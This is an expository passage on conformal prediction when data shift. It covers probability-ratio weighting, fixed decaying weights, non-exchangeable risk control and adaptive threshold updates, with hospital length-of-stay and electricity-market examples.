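Weighting by a ratio of probabilities also works for ordinary prediction sets. Tibshirani and colleagues introduced this version in 2019 for covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of the answer for a given input stays the same. Each calibration patient gets the weight

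w(x) = (probability of x among new patients) / (probability of x among calibration patients).

The threshold is the lowest score at which the weighted share of calibration scores reaches 1 − α, with the new patient's weight included as if that patient's score were infinite. For example, if the share of patients over 70 rises from 20% to 50%, each older calibration patient counts 2.5 times and each younger one 0.625 times. The guarantee holds for any predictor, but the weighting reduces precision, so 500 patients with these weights give only about as much precision as 320 equally weighted ones.

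In the blood-test example, weighting would restore the simple predictor's coverage when the patients become sicker, because the expected stay for a given test result has not changed. The weights would have to depend on the test result even though the predictor ignores it. Weighting on the recorded values would not help after the new machine arrives, because the same reading now means a shorter stay.

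Hu and Su make a similar point about language models. If the input is only the question, it is identical in both rounds, so every weight is 1 and the weighting has no effect. One could include the conversation in the input, but computing the weights would then require the probability of each possible conversation, which nobody knows if an adversary writes the conversation.

#### Weights that do not require a known ratio

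Barber and colleagues instead use fixed weights, for instance 0.99 for the most recent patient, 0.99² for the one before, and so on. Choosing them requires only a rough idea of which cases resemble the new one. Suppose the score distribution drifts by a distance of 0.0001 with each patient. With 500 independent calibration patients, their bound on the loss of coverage is 5 percentage points with equal weights and 1.9 points with the decaying weights. If nothing has drifted, fixed weights still guarantee exactly 1 − α, whereas estimated ratios do not. But the threshold varies about as much as it would with 200 equally weighted patients. On Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below 90% for a long period, while that of the weighted version stayed close to 90%.

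Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, extend fixed weights to other monotone losses. If losses lie between A and B, the user picks the smallest λ for which

(Σᵢ wᵢ Lᵢ(λ) + B) / (Σᵢ wᵢ + 1) ≤ α,

where Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration case i. The expected loss is then at most

α + (B − A) · Σᵢ w̃ᵢ · d(Z, Zⁱ).

The distances in this bound are between lists of complete examples, not lists of scores. So the bound is no tighter for a predictor that ignores the variables that changed, even though that predictor's actual risk may hardly change.

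### Adjusting the threshold as answers arrive

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, makes no assumption about how the data change. It widens the interval after each miss and narrows it after each success. Li (2026), in *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration*, analyses a version that moves the threshold directly:

new threshold = old threshold + γ · (miss − α),

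where "miss" is 1 or 0 and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 days, a miss adds 0.45 days to the margin and a covered patient subtracts 0.05.

After M patients, the total change in the threshold equals γ times the number of misses minus γαM. The threshold cannot drift far. Once it exceeds the largest possible error it can only fall, and once it drops below zero every patient is a miss and it rises. If no error exceeds B, the share of misses therefore differs from α by at most

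(B/γ + 1) / M.

With errors of at most 30 days and γ = 0.5 days, the difference is at most 6.1 percentage points after 1,000 patients and 0.6 points after 10,000. Increasing γ to 3 days lowers the 1,000-patient limit to 1.1 points, but the margin then widens by 2.7 days after every miss.

This argument holds regardless of where the errors came from. The patients may change, and the hospital may replace the predictor halfway through without restarting the procedure, as long as the errors stay within the same limit. The update requires only knowing whether each set contained the answer, so it still works for the search tool that reveals the right document only when it finds it, but not for patients whose outcomes nobody checks.

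The result applies to the share of misses over a finished period and gives no guarantee for the next patient. After a sudden change, the adaptive threshold can be far too low for many patients, with later intervals that are too wide offsetting the extra misses.

Li studies changes whose date is known in advance. When Australia's electricity market switched to settling prices every five minutes in October 2021, a 90% interval fixed beforehand covered only 51.5% of the next 400 days. A forecaster who needs the next interval to be reliable can discard all errors from before the change and compute a new threshold from later errors. In a simulation with a large change, this brought coverage at the 50th forecast within 3.5 points of 90% on average, compared with 5.2 points for the best of five adaptive methods that were not given the date. For a smaller change, discarding old errors can do more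 harm than good. In tests around central bank decisions, the new threshold did worse than all five adaptive methods.

A hospital knows the date it installs a new predictor. If only the predictor has changed, the hospital can rescore its old calibration patients and keep using all of them. If the new predictor also changes which patients are tested or how staff treat them, the old records no longer reflect current practice, and the hospital has to collect new labels after the switch.
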